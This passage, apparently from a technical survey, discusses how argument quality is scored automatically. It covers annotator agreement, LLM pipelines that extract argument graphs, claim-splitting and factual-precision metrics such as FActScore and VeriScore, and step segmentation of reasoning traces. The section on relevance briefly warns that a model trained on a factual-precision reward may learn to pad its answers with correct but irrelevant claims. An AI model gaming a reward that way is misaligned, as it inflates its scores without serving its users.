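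People agree least on how good an argument is. Wachsmuth and colleagues published alphas for their experts ranging from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, but each is for the two experts who agreed most on that dimension. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues calculated alpha for all three experts and got 0.17 to 0.45, depending on the dimension, and 0.40 overall. Alpha was 0.37 for their student raters and only 0.25 for students and experts together. Even the student figure is inflated, because where more than three students had rated a text, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best.

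Reporting agreement only among the raters who agree most can raise the figure a lot. In the pilot, alpha for all seven raters was at most 0.22 on any dimension, while the best three raters for each dimension reached between 0.23 and 0.60. Seven people form 35 different groups of three, so one group is likely to agree fairly well by luck. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) also reports agreement among the top three of its five annotators. A reader who wants to know how well a new annotator would do needs the figure for all the annotators.

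Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5 and 98 per cent of the texts, depending on the dimension. High percentages are easy to reach on this measure, because if three raters each picked one of three scores at random with equal probability, at least two would match 78 per cent of the time.

The experts' ratings also show the rare-label problem. Alpha across all three experts was 0.17 for both global sufficiency and appropriateness of style, but all three gave the same score to 44.7 per cent of texts for global sufficiency and to only 17.4 per cent for appropriateness. Most texts got the lowest score for global sufficiency because they answered no objections, so chance agreement was high. Researchers could improve the global sufficiency labels by adding more texts that answer objections, while a clearer definition would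 probably help more for appropriateness.

### Error or another reading

Researchers disagree about whether annotators who give different labels have made a mistake. For example, in the bus text, one annotator draws an attack from statement 5, "A state grant covers the difference", to statement 4, "Electric buses cost more to buy". Another draws an undercut from statement 5, aimed at the step from statement 4 to statement 1, "The city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones". If they draw the other three arrows the same way, three of each annotator's four arrows match, and F1 is 0.75.

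They disagree because "cost" in statement 4 has two possible meanings, and the text doesn't make clear which one the writer meant. If it means the manufacturer's price, statement 4 is still true after the grant, and statement 5 is an undercut. If it means what the city pays, the grant makes statement 4 false, and statement 5 attacks it directly.

The traditional approach is to choose one label and treat the other as an error. Training and testing are simpler with one reference label for each item, and many disagreements are plainly mistakes, as when an annotator of Stab and Gurevych's essay corpus failed to split sentences. Clearer guidelines can also prevent repeated disputes, for example with a rule that a reply is an undercut if it leaves the objection true. But agreement on a convention doesn't show that the convention is right. This rule also wouldn't settle the bus example, because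 the annotators disagree about whether statement 4 is still true.

Other researchers want to keep the different labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls this "human label variation" and cites work that traces it to ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation and characteristics of the annotators. It also cites evidence that models trained on data that keeps the disagreements better reflect the range of human interpretations. If three of five annotators chose an attack for statement 5 and two chose an undercut, the data would record 60 per cent attack and 40 per cent undercut, instead of attack as the only correct label.

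The best evidence for this approach comes from cases where annotators explain their choices. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), five people identified what a connecting word such as "however" referred back to. All five chose the same target in only 38 per cent of cases. In one passage, a sentence reports what a speaker named Kwasniewski emphasised, and the next sentence contains "however". Some annotators read the second sentence as the writer's contrast with what Kwasniewski had chosen to emphasise, while others read it as a continuation of his speech. Their comments make both readings look reasonable, and it is hard to see what error an adjudicator would correct.

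*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the difficulty of each item, the tendencies of individual annotators, and the tendency of particular pairs to agree or differ. In its case study, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently differed, so the paper concludes that the disagreement was systematic variation, not random noise. This is plausible, but systematic labels can still be wrong. Two annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way would also agree with each other and differ from everyone else. The uneven batches in the enthymeme corpus could have either explanation.

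Asking annotators for their reasons is the most direct way to tell an error from a second reading of the text. *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes some newer datasets that collect an explanation with each label. An annotator who reads a colleague's explanation and admits missing a word made an error, but one who still defends the original label may have found a second reading. Adjudication meetings produce the same information, but it is lost if researchers publish only the final label. Publishing each annotator's label and reasons along with the final label would let developers choose which labels to use.

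The effect of labeling statement 5 an attack or an undercut depends on the scorer. A scorer that counts answered objections would give the bus text the same score either way. One that measures the share of premises left unchallenged would give 3/4 if the label is attack, because statement 4 is then challenged, and 4/4 if it is undercut.

### The ceiling on later results

Unreliable labels also limit how well any scorer can appear to do. If the errors in the scorer's output and in the human labels are random and independent, the correlation that researchers observe is:

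observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scorer × reliability of the labels)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts. The rest is random error, which adds spread to both the human labels and the automated scores but doesn't make them rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the human labels have a reliability of 0.64 and the scorer 0.81. Even if the scorer and the annotators measure exactly the same quality, so that the true correlation is 1, the observed correlation will be only √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 might reject the scorer, even though its only fault is random error and more than half of the shortfall comes from the labels.

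The overall alpha of 0.40 for the expert ratings of argument quality can serve as a rough estimate of one expert's reliability, though alpha is not quite the same quantity. On that estimate, a scorer that measured quality perfectly would correlate with a single expert's ratings at √0.40, or 0.63. Averaging several experts' ratings cancels out some of the random error. With three experts, the reliability of the average is (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67, and the perfect scorer's correlation rises to √0.67, or 0.82. The same limit applies when researchers compare a language-model judge with human raters.

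The formula fails if the errors are not independent. If both the annotators and the scorer favour long texts, this shared bias raises the correlation, possibly above the calculated ceiling. The formula can also mislead when annotators disagree because they interpret a text differently. A scorer that matched one group of annotators perfectly would look mediocre against the average of two groups, even if both groups had good reasons for their labels.

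## Extracting claims, premises and the links between them

Software that extracts an argument graph has to make the same decisions as human annotators. Pirozelli and colleagues published one of the more complete systems, a chain of prompts, in May 2026. The bus text is short enough to trace through that chain, and the walk-through below assumes that the language model answers every prompt sensibly.

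### From text to graph

The first step is segmentation, finding the stretches of text that contribute to the argument (its components). All five sentences of the bus text are components. If the text had opened with "Buses have run in this city since 1923", the model should have left that sentence out. Ordinary prose is harder to segment because one sentence can contain more than one component. "Although electric buses cost more to buy, a state grant covers the difference" contains both statement 4 and statement 5, but a program that split texts at full stops would treat them as one.

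Two optional steps tidy the list. One merges components that repeat or elaborate the same point. This helps with long texts, but the model could reasonably merge statements 2 and 3, because the trial result spells out the saving. The graph would then have no separate piece of evidence. The other step rewrites each component to make sense on its own. Statement 5 might become "A state grant covers the difference in purchase price between electric and diesel buses". Rewriting can also hide an ambiguity. If the model changes statement 4 to "Manufacturers charge more for electric buses", the graph shows only one of the two possible meanings of "cost", and its readers would not know about the other.

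Many systems next label each component's type, for example as a major claim, a claim or a premise. Pirozelli and colleagues instead derive types from the finished graph when they need them to compare their system with others. The main conclusion becomes the major claim, components attached directly to it become claims, and everything lower down becomes a premise, so a wrong link can produce a wrong type. Statements 2 and 4 would be claims, and 3 and 5 would be premises.

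With the next prompt, the system identifies the main conclusion, which is statement 1 in the bus text. It can't handle a text with an unstated conclusion, such as the bus text without statement 1.

The system then searches for premises recursively. It gives the model the full text, the list of components and one target, and asks which components support or attack that target. Each component in the answer joins a queue and later becomes a target itself. The search starts from the main conclusion and works down level by level:

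| Target | Components not yet visited | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 supports it, 4 attacks it |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 3 supports it |
| 4 | 5 | 5 attacks it |

The search ends after the third prompt because no components are left. The method's advantage is that the model never has to work out the whole structure at once.

The model can select only unvisited components as premises, which prevents cycles. For example, when the target is statement 2, the model can't select statement 1 as a premise because it has already been visited. Otherwise, the two statements could support each other without either having any independent justification. The rule also guarantees that the search ends.

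The ban on cycles prevents the graph from showing circular reasoning, which people do use and a scorer should detect. Suppose a writer says that the grant is safe because the city has budgeted for it, and that the city has budgeted for it because the grant is safe. The search records whichever link it finds first and can't record the other. A later step, which attaches components that the search missed, can detect a loop among them, but it then merges the looping statements into one, so the graph still doesn't show the circularity.

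A further optional step determines whether premises support a conclusion jointly or independently. Another checks whether each attack is an undercut. For the attack from 5 on 4, the model would check whether 5 instead targets the step from 4 to 1.

The unstated premises the system adds can expose an assumption behind an argument. One test argument concludes that God must guide beavers, since they build complex dams without any accumulated culture. The system added the premise that God exists and can inspire animals to exceed their natural capacities. But the added premises can also be repetitive. For an argument about the causes of the universe, the system added the same sentence twice. For one about thieves slipping past a guard, it added several versions of the assumption that a well-trained guard would be awake and watching. A scorer that counted premises would give higher scores for this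 repetition.

When assembling the graph, the system can delete any direct arrow between two components that a longer path already connects. If statement 3 had arrows to both 2 and 1, the system would delete the arrow to 1. This usually makes the diagram clearer, but the rule applies whether the arrows in the longer path mean support or attack. Suppose the model also drew a support arrow from 5 to 1, because the city would lose the grant money if it kept its diesel buses. The system would delete that arrow because a path already runs from 5 through 4 to 1, and the graph would no longer show a separate reason for buying the buses.

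### One prompt or several

Pirozelli and colleagues argue that language models struggle to keep a long argument consistent in a single pass, so they divide the work into stages. They did not test their pipeline against a single prompt, so their results neither support nor refute this claim. Working in stages lets a developer inspect each intermediate result and replace one step without rebuilding the rest. The main drawback is that later stages rarely repair earlier mistakes. If the first prompt misses statement 5, for example, the later prompts cannot link it to the rest of the argument.

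A joint system handles all the tasks together, so that its decisions about components can affect its decisions about links, and vice versa. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (2025) describes a joint system in which a language model builds the structure using a fixed set of actions. The paper also notes that links are hard to find because two related statements can be at opposite ends of a paragraph, with several others between them.

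The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq, 2025). Cabessa and colleagues fine-tuned open models, training them further on labelled examples. Given components that people had already marked, the models had to label each component's type, find the links between components and label each link. Cabessa and colleagues conclude that one model trained on all three tasks does worse than a separate model for each.

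Their results on Stab and Gurevych's 402 student essays are more mixed. When the input included markup for the introduction, body and conclusion, separate training scored 0.3 to 6.9 points higher than joint training on every task. Without the markup, its lead was at most 0.5 points, and the joint model was 2.9 points better at telling support from attack. On public comments about debt collection, the score for labelling links was 73.5 with separate training and 41.0 with joint training. This gap may be partly because the separate model was given the linked pairs, while the joint model had to find them.

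### Prompting or fine-tuning

Prompting needs little or no training data, and a developer can change the definition of a premise by editing a sentence. Fine-tuning needs labelled texts but teaches a model the conventions of a particular set of labels. The difference can be large in segmentation. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026), in *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, had small open models put an opening and a closing tag around each component in raw text. They then compared the results with human labels word by word, recording whether each word began a component, continued one or lay outside. The F1 scores on the student essays were:

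| Model | Fine-tuned | Prompted with examples | Prompted without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning where annotators usually draw boundaries. The fine-tuned Llama model's score rises from 0.71 to 0.86 if the measure ignores the distinction between starting a component and continuing one. Caputo and colleagues found that models tended to drop seemingly uninformative opening words that annotators kept.

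The table also gives little information about large models, which may need less training. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models from 2024 could judge whether online comments used particular arguments from a prepared list. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a small Llama model from 0.65 to 0.76, but larger models reached 0.73 with prompts alone. A developer with no labelled data would therefore lose little by prompting a larger model on a task like this. Fine-tuned models can also do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on.

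### Given segments or raw text

Researchers often give a system components that people have already marked. This shows which of the later steps is failing, but it skips finding the components, which any scorer of new texts has to do. Cabessa and colleagues start from marked components for every score they report. Their best results on the essays were 89.5 for types, 83.5 for links and 95.9 for telling support from attack, but to get the 95.9 the system was also told which components were linked. One model's score for finding links rose from 81.2 to 92.8 when the input included each component's type.

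When Caputo and colleagues replaced human segments with automatic ones, F1 for component types fell by 0.044 to 0.066 on the essays, depending on the model, and hardly changed on abstracts of medical trials. With an earlier system, published by Morio and colleagues in 2022, F1 had fallen by 0.130 on the essays. The smaller drop is progress, though some of it may come from how Caputo and colleagues match segments. They pair each predicted component with the reference component it overlaps most and average recall over these pairs, so a component that the model missed entirely doesn't lower recall.

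### What the accuracy figures cover

Pirozelli and colleagues first tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook, whose author had drawn the reference diagrams. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time. Its F1 for components was 75.7 out of 100, and it got 80.6 per cent of links right. The link figure omits arguments in which the system found fewer than two of the reference components, so it excludes some of the worst failures.

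The two annotators rated the graphs from 1 to 3, and their average ratings ranged from 2.85, for sorting premises into linked and independent, to 2.96, for completeness. The 2.90 for undercuts is less impressive than it looks, because only eight arguments contained any and a graph that didn't need an undercut could still receive a 3. If the other 34 arguments all received a 3, the eight averaged about 2.5. The texts were also short, averaging 332 characters, not much longer than the bus text.

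The system did far worse on two public datasets, the student essays and a set of medical abstracts. For these tests Pirozelli and colleagues used a simpler version, which did not enforce the ban on cycles. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, alongside those of Morio and colleagues' trained system:

| System and input | Essays: components | Essays: links | Abstracts: components | Abstracts: links |
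|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues, raw text | 33.0 | 0.4 | 59.7 | 20.8 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, given components | – | 22.9 | – | 51.5 |
| Morio and colleagues, raw text | 85.2 | 55.7 | 70.9 | 39.7 |

Pirozelli and colleagues present the 51.5 as an improvement of almost 12 points on the earlier system. The comparison is unfair because only their system received the human-marked components.

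They blame the poor results from raw text mainly on strict scoring. A component counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and the system also lost credit for any links to a component that didn't match. When they accepted components with 60 per cent overlap, the F1 for components on the essays was about 82. This explanation is convincing for components, but it can't account for all the missing links. Even with perfect components, the system scored 22.9 for links on the essays, less than half the earlier system's score from raw text.

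Essay length may be part of the reason. In experiments by Cabessa and colleagues, one model's score for links fell from 81.2 to 65.6 when it had to search a whole essay instead of a single paragraph. The annotators followed guidelines that allowed links only within paragraphs, so a system also loses points for linking statements across paragraphs.

Newer models score much higher on a narrower task. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two collections. In the UKP corpus, the model had to decide whether a sentence argued for a position, argued against it, or made no argument. In Args.me, a collection from debate websites, it had to choose only between for and against. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0 per cent of the time on UKP and 91.9 per cent on Args.me, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. A vote among the four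 answers raised these figures to 80.4 and 92.4 per cent.

About 56 per cent of the UKP sentences are labelled "no argument", so a program that always chose that label would be right more than half the time. Neither task involves segmentation or links between statements. A system could correctly label statement 4 as "against" electric buses without detecting that statement 5 is a reply to it.

The errors still matter for graph extraction. GPT-5.2 often treated neutral sentences as arguments. The three best models also seemed to rely on what people usually say about a topic. On the death penalty, 43 per cent of their errors were neutral sentences that they labelled as opposition. The largest group of errors, about 6,900 across the models, involved contrasts with words such as "but" or "although". One model misinterpreted a sentence that began "We are strong supporters of the second amendment,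 but" and went on to call for action to keep guns out of the wrong hands. Writers often use the same construction to raise an objection and answer it, so a scorer that rewards answered objections has to interpret it correctly.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the reference labels. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator re-examine 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 and the original labels disagreed, and the annotator judged the model's answer correct on 87. Correcting only those labels would raise the model's accuracy on that topic from about 78 to about 82 per cent. The annotator did not check the sentences on which the model and the labels agreed, and some of those answers may also be wrong.

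*ArgBench* (April 2026) covers more of the pipeline, with 16 argument mining tasks among its 46. These include four on segmentation, three on component types and six on links. GPT-4.1 had the highest average on the mining tasks, with an F1 of 0.597 when the prompt included four examples. It scored 0.536 without examples and 0.542 when told to think step by step. In most of these tasks, the model only has to label a given sentence or pair of statements.

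Segmentation can be much harder than the average score suggests. On a collection of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned model reached 0.270. Caputo and colleagues reported 0.91 for a fine-tuned model, but they used tidier texts and gave credit word by word, while *ArgBench* requires an exact match for the whole segment. Neither set of results measures how well models segment arguments in general. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

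### How errors compound

An accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent for a single step can still produce mostly wrong graphs. Suppose a system gets each component right 90 per cent of the time and, once it has two correct components, gets the link between them right 80 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that one complete link is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65

A chain of three links has four components, so the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁴ × 0.8³, or 34 per cent. The bus graph has five components and four links, so the system would get all of it right 24 per cent of the time.

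Errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster in difficult texts, which leaves more of the other texts free of errors. If 90 per cent of components are right and errors are independent, 59 per cent of five-component texts will have every component right. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of the texts, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Within a single text, however, one early mistake can cause many others. If the recursive search starts from the wrong main conclusion, every later prompt is about a position in the wrong graph. Average accuracy per step doesn't measure how often this happens, so developers also need to report how many complete graphs are right.

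### Comparing an extracted graph with a reference graph

To score a graph, researchers first match its components with those in a reference graph, either exactly or by word overlap. They then count the arrows that connect the same components in both graphs and calculate F1. A stricter version also requires the arrows to have the same label (support or attack).

Suppose the reference graph for the bus text has arrows from 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 1 and 5 to 4. A system merges statements 2 and 3 into one component, "Electric buses cost less to run, as a trial on one route showed", and its record of that component keeps all the words of both originals. It links the component to 1 and gets the other two arrows right. Many readers would accept that graph. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often merged sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart, and they did not consider this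 necessarily wrong.

The extracted graph has four components and the reference has five. Three match exactly, so F1 for components is 6/9, or 0.67. The extracted graph has three links and the reference has four. Two match exactly, so F1 for links is 4/7, or 0.57.

Matching by overlap improves the score for components but not for links. The merged component pairs with statement 3, which supplies 14 of its 20 words, and F1 for components rises to 8/9, or 0.89. But the merged component points to statement 1, while statement 3 in the reference points to statement 2. The link therefore still counts as wrong, and F1 for links stays at 0.57.

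Researchers can also compare whole graphs by edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. If the merged component is allowed to pair with statement 2, the distance here is two, because only statement 3 and its arrow need to be added. The merger therefore counts as a small difference, which seems closer to how a reader would see it.

Measures based on shared words can also give a low score when a system chooses a different passage that makes the same point. In an example from Guida and colleagues, the argument was that gay people should have the same rights as straight people. The annotator had marked a sentence saying that it isn't our job to tell people what to do, while the model chose one saying that love is equal whoever the couple are. Both sentences express the argument, but the model's answer scored only 0.08 out of 1 because they share so few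 words. A measure based on meaning gave much higher scores across the test, though Guida and colleagues warn that such measures can be too generous.

Instead of relying on a single reference graph, people can judge the extracted graph against the text, as the two annotators did for the textbook arguments, but this is slow and the ratings may be lenient. Researchers can also compare the graph with several human graphs and keep the best match, if the corpus includes more than one for each text. Developers may benefit most from checking whether the differences between the graphs change the final score. Merging statements 2 and 3 would not affect a count of answered objections, but it would lower a score based on claims backed by separate evidence.

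## Checking claims against evidence

An argument graph can show that statement 3 of the bus text supports statement 2, but not whether the trial took place. To check that, a scorer has to compare the text with an outside source. Claim checkers search an encyclopedia, the web or the source the writer cites for evidence on each atomic claim. The usual score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

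### Factual precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined this score for biographies written by language models:

factual precision = supported atomic claims / all atomic claims

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its texts, excluding prompts it did not answer. Min and colleagues scored atomic claims rather than whole sentences because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When people checked its biographies against Wikipedia, the ChatGPT of the time scored 58.3 per cent.

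The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but arguments often don't. In statement 3, the size of the saving matters most, but the formula would give equal weight to the claim that a trial took place. Min and colleagues themselves consider the metric unsuitable for debatable claims.

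Factual precision also doesn't measure what a text leaves out, since every claim in an incomplete text can be correct. One biography of Mary I of England, for example, reported her exclusion from the succession but not how she regained her place in it and became queen.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed several parts of the method. Their metric extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, so it skips advice, fiction and opinions. It reads the surrounding sentences to work out what words such as "he" refer to, and it uses Google results instead of Wikipedia. It also combines precision with a measure of how many supported claims the text contains:

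P = S / n
R = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*S* is the number of supported claims and *n* is the number of extracted claims. *K* is the number of supported claims needed for *R* to reach 1, which Song and colleagues set at the median number of claims in answers to similar prompts. If evidence supports 6 of a text's 8 claims and *K* is 10, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.6 and F1@K is 0.67. The score is 0 when *S* is 0. Researchers still use this formula, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

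Although R is called recall, it only counts claims, so the biography of Mary I could get full marks for R by including enough other facts, without filling the gap in the story. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. This also gives writers a reason to pad a text with trivially true claims.

### How splitting changes the score

Suppose the trial report says that the saving was 20 per cent, not the 30 per cent given in statement 3. The score for the statement then depends on how the software splits it:

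| Atomic claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole statement | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| The trial was on one route; it cut fuel and maintenance spending; the saving was 30 per cent | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| There was a trial; it was on one route; it cut fuel spending; it cut maintenance spending; the combined saving was 30 per cent | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |

Splitting can also turn a true statement into false claims. Suppose fuel spending fell from $200,000 to $120,000 and maintenance spending fell from $100,000 to $90,000. Together they fell by 30 per cent, so statement 3 is true. But if the software splits it into "the trial cut fuel spending by 30 per cent" and "the trial cut maintenance spending by 30 per cent", both are false, because the falls were 40 and 10 per cent. The statement then scores 0 out of 2 because the software split it incorrectly.

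Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting method matters. They judged splits by coverage (how much of the sentence's information the claims include), atomicity (how far each claim is limited to one piece of information) and coherence (whether the sentence makes each claim). For statement 3, "there was a trial" on its own would have poor coverage, the unsplit statement would have poor atomicity, and "the trial lasted a year" would be incoherent.

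Researchers applied different methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies, written by 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1 to 35.3 per cent. Most of the variation in scores came from one method, which relied on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Without it, the scores ranged from 33.0 to 35.3 per cent. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0 per cent, so finer splitting doesn't consistently raise or lower the average.

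The effect on a single model can be larger. GPT-4 scored 54.8 per cent with the coarsest method and 51.1 per cent with the finest. It ranked first of the 12 models with every method except the parser-based one. With that method it ranked third, behind ChatGPT and a version of Alpaca that scored much lower than GPT-4 with the other methods.

Wanner and colleagues also proposed DecompScore, which scores the splitting itself by the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. It rewards coverage and atomicity, but it can also reward repetition. In an example from Song and colleagues, software split a description of Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. A safer step, which Wanner and colleagues recommend, is to delete any claim that the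 original sentence doesn't support before checking the rest.

### Whether splitting makes checking more accurate

The main argument for splitting a claim into parts is that supported parts can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker that reads a three-part claim as a whole may accept it because the evidence strongly supports two of the parts. Checking the parts separately prevents this only if the scorer combines the verdicts sensibly. The paper describes its rule for combining them in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole. A majority vote would still accept the claim in this example, because two of its three parts are supported.

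Tests of whether splitting claims improves accuracy have given mixed results. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and helped only some specialised checkers. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several studies that found no consistent gain across checkers and lengths of text. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made checking worse, mainly because some questions drew the model towards side issues. For statement 3, a question about who organised the trial might do this.

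*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On one dataset, splitting claims raised F1 by 0.0625 when each part had its own evidence, but hardly changed it when all parts shared the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding noisy parts without matching evidence lowered F1 by 0.0672. A developer who splits claims should therefore search for evidence on each part.

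Current software seems to split factual prose into claims fairly faithfully. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand. Only one claim misstated the original text, though another 13 made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, found faults in 11 of 120 splits, most of them minor. Correcting the faults changed the average score over the whole sample by only 0.006. Neither check used argumentative texts, where opinions and causal claims are likely to be harder to split.

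*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it. The software draws a graph of the people, things and dates that a sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two of its nodes are more than three links apart, a language model checks the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks each link, then searches again for evidence on the links it couldn't settle. If any link is refuted, the whole sentence counts as refuted. The method had the best average score in tests with five groups of language models. It keeps the full sentence available throughout, which should help with statements such as "cut fuel and maintenance spending by 30 per cent", whose meaning changes when they are split.

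### Truth, support and relevance

A premise can be true without its cited source saying so, and it can be both true and properly sourced without helping the argument. The bus text could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Case | Is it true? | Does the cited source say it? | Does it bear on the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives a saving of 30 per cent but leaves out a month of repairs, without which the figure is wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
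| The saving was 30 per cent, but the writer cites a page with no figures | Yes | No | Yes |
| The writer adds that the trial route opened in 1923 and cites a history of the city | Yes | Yes | No |

FActScore checks claims against a source that the evaluator chooses. Min and colleagues designed it this way because sources can disagree and users trust different ones. VeriScore uses search results as a proxy for truth. Neither metric checks whether the writer's own citation supports the claim, and the presence of a citation is a poor guide to whether a claim is supported. In the 2023 biographies from Perplexity, a search engine that uses a language model, 36.0 per cent of supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6 per cent of unsupported ones.

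Relevance gets less attention. The people who labelled the FActScore biographies could mark a claim as irrelevant, which lowered the score, but the automated version checks only whether each claim is true, usually using passages from Wikipedia. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that removing claims irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. Ignoring relevance matters more when factual precision is a training reward, because a model may learn to add correct but irrelevant statements, as Liu and Wang (2026) warn in *Think Through Uncertainty*.

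Some checkers have a label for irrelevance. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Since each claim gets only one label, the results can't show that a claim is both supported and irrelevant. Labeling support and relevance separately would avoid this.

A claim can be relevant to the question without supporting or opposing the conclusion. "The city has 80 diesel buses" is relevant to whether the city should replace them, but without further premises it favours neither side. To test whether a premise supports or opposes the conclusion, a scorer has to compare the two, which a search for evidence about the premise doesn't do.

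### How well checkers agree with people

Agreement on an overall score can hide many wrong verdicts. Suppose people find support for 60 of 100 claims. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 claims and wrongly rejects another 10 also gives a score of 60 per cent, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. These errors may cancel out over thousands of claims, but they are less likely to in a text as short as the bus argument.

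Min and colleagues reported that their best automated checkers came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. They acknowledged that individual verdicts were less reliable and that the best checker varied with the model that had written the text. Their results also show that closeness to the human score is a weak test of a checker. For texts by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labelling claims at random would miss the human score of 42.5 per cent by only 7.5 points, while a Llama model that read retrieved passages missed it by 14.1.

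In a study by Song and colleagues, three annotators checked the same 50 claims against search results and agreed unanimously on 82 per cent of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. The best open model the researchers trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.84 against human labels. Stronger models may now do better, but they can still check claims only against the evidence that the search finds.

Changes in the set-up can also affect scores more than the differences researchers want to measure. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with five methods meant to make it more factual. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the language model used as judge moved the scores more than any of the methods did.

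### Where checking fails

Searches often find too little evidence to judge a claim. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55 per cent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 per cent and were inconclusive for the other 42 per cent. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a low score may mean that a text is false or that the search found too little. If the city never published its trial report, statement 3 could be true and still count as unsupported. Web searches can also cause errors by returning evidence from the wrong time, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports. A page from last year might confirm a state grant that has since ended.

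Other claims, such as statement 5, lose their meaning outside the text. Rewriting them to stand alone risks misinterpreting them, as in graph extraction. The checker might take "the difference" to mean the whole gap in price when the writer meant only the part that the city would otherwise pay.

Opinions need different treatment. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity and found that five were subjective, including praise copied from a journalist. VeriScore ignores opinions to avoid penalising them, so the bus text would get the same score whether or not the other statements justified statement 1.

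A causal claim can lack support even when evidence confirms every fact in it. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory strengthened the reputation. The word "cut" in Statement 3 raises the same problem. A report that spending fell by 30 per cent during the trial would confirm the figure, but the cause might have been a fall in energy prices or a mild winter. A checker that accepted the report as full support would not establish whether electric buses would produce the saving again, which is what matters most to the city.

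## Checking whether the steps follow

Even if every premise in a text is true, the conclusion may not follow. Step scorers test whether it does, mostly in mathematical reasoning traces. Ordinary arguments such as the bus text need a different method, and some researchers restate them in formal logic so that a program can check whether the conclusion follows.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A scorer first has to split the text into steps. The simplest rules count every sentence or paragraph as a step. But the layout of a reasoning trace depends on the texts the model was trained to imitate, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, so two models can write the same reasoning in very different numbers of steps.

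*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set for step scorers, uses solutions from 12 language models. Some solutions had so many paragraph breaks that single steps made no sense on their own, while others packed several steps into one long paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete step. The model also changed the content of under 0.5 per cent of solutions, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer had changed.

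Traces from newer reasoning models are harder to score because they contain hesitation, false starts and corrections, which better paragraph breaks don't solve. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a wrong step gets a low score even if the model takes it back in the next sentence. A scorer that rates a trace by its lowest step score would then mark the trace down for a mistake the model had found and fixed.

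### Three kinds of step scorer

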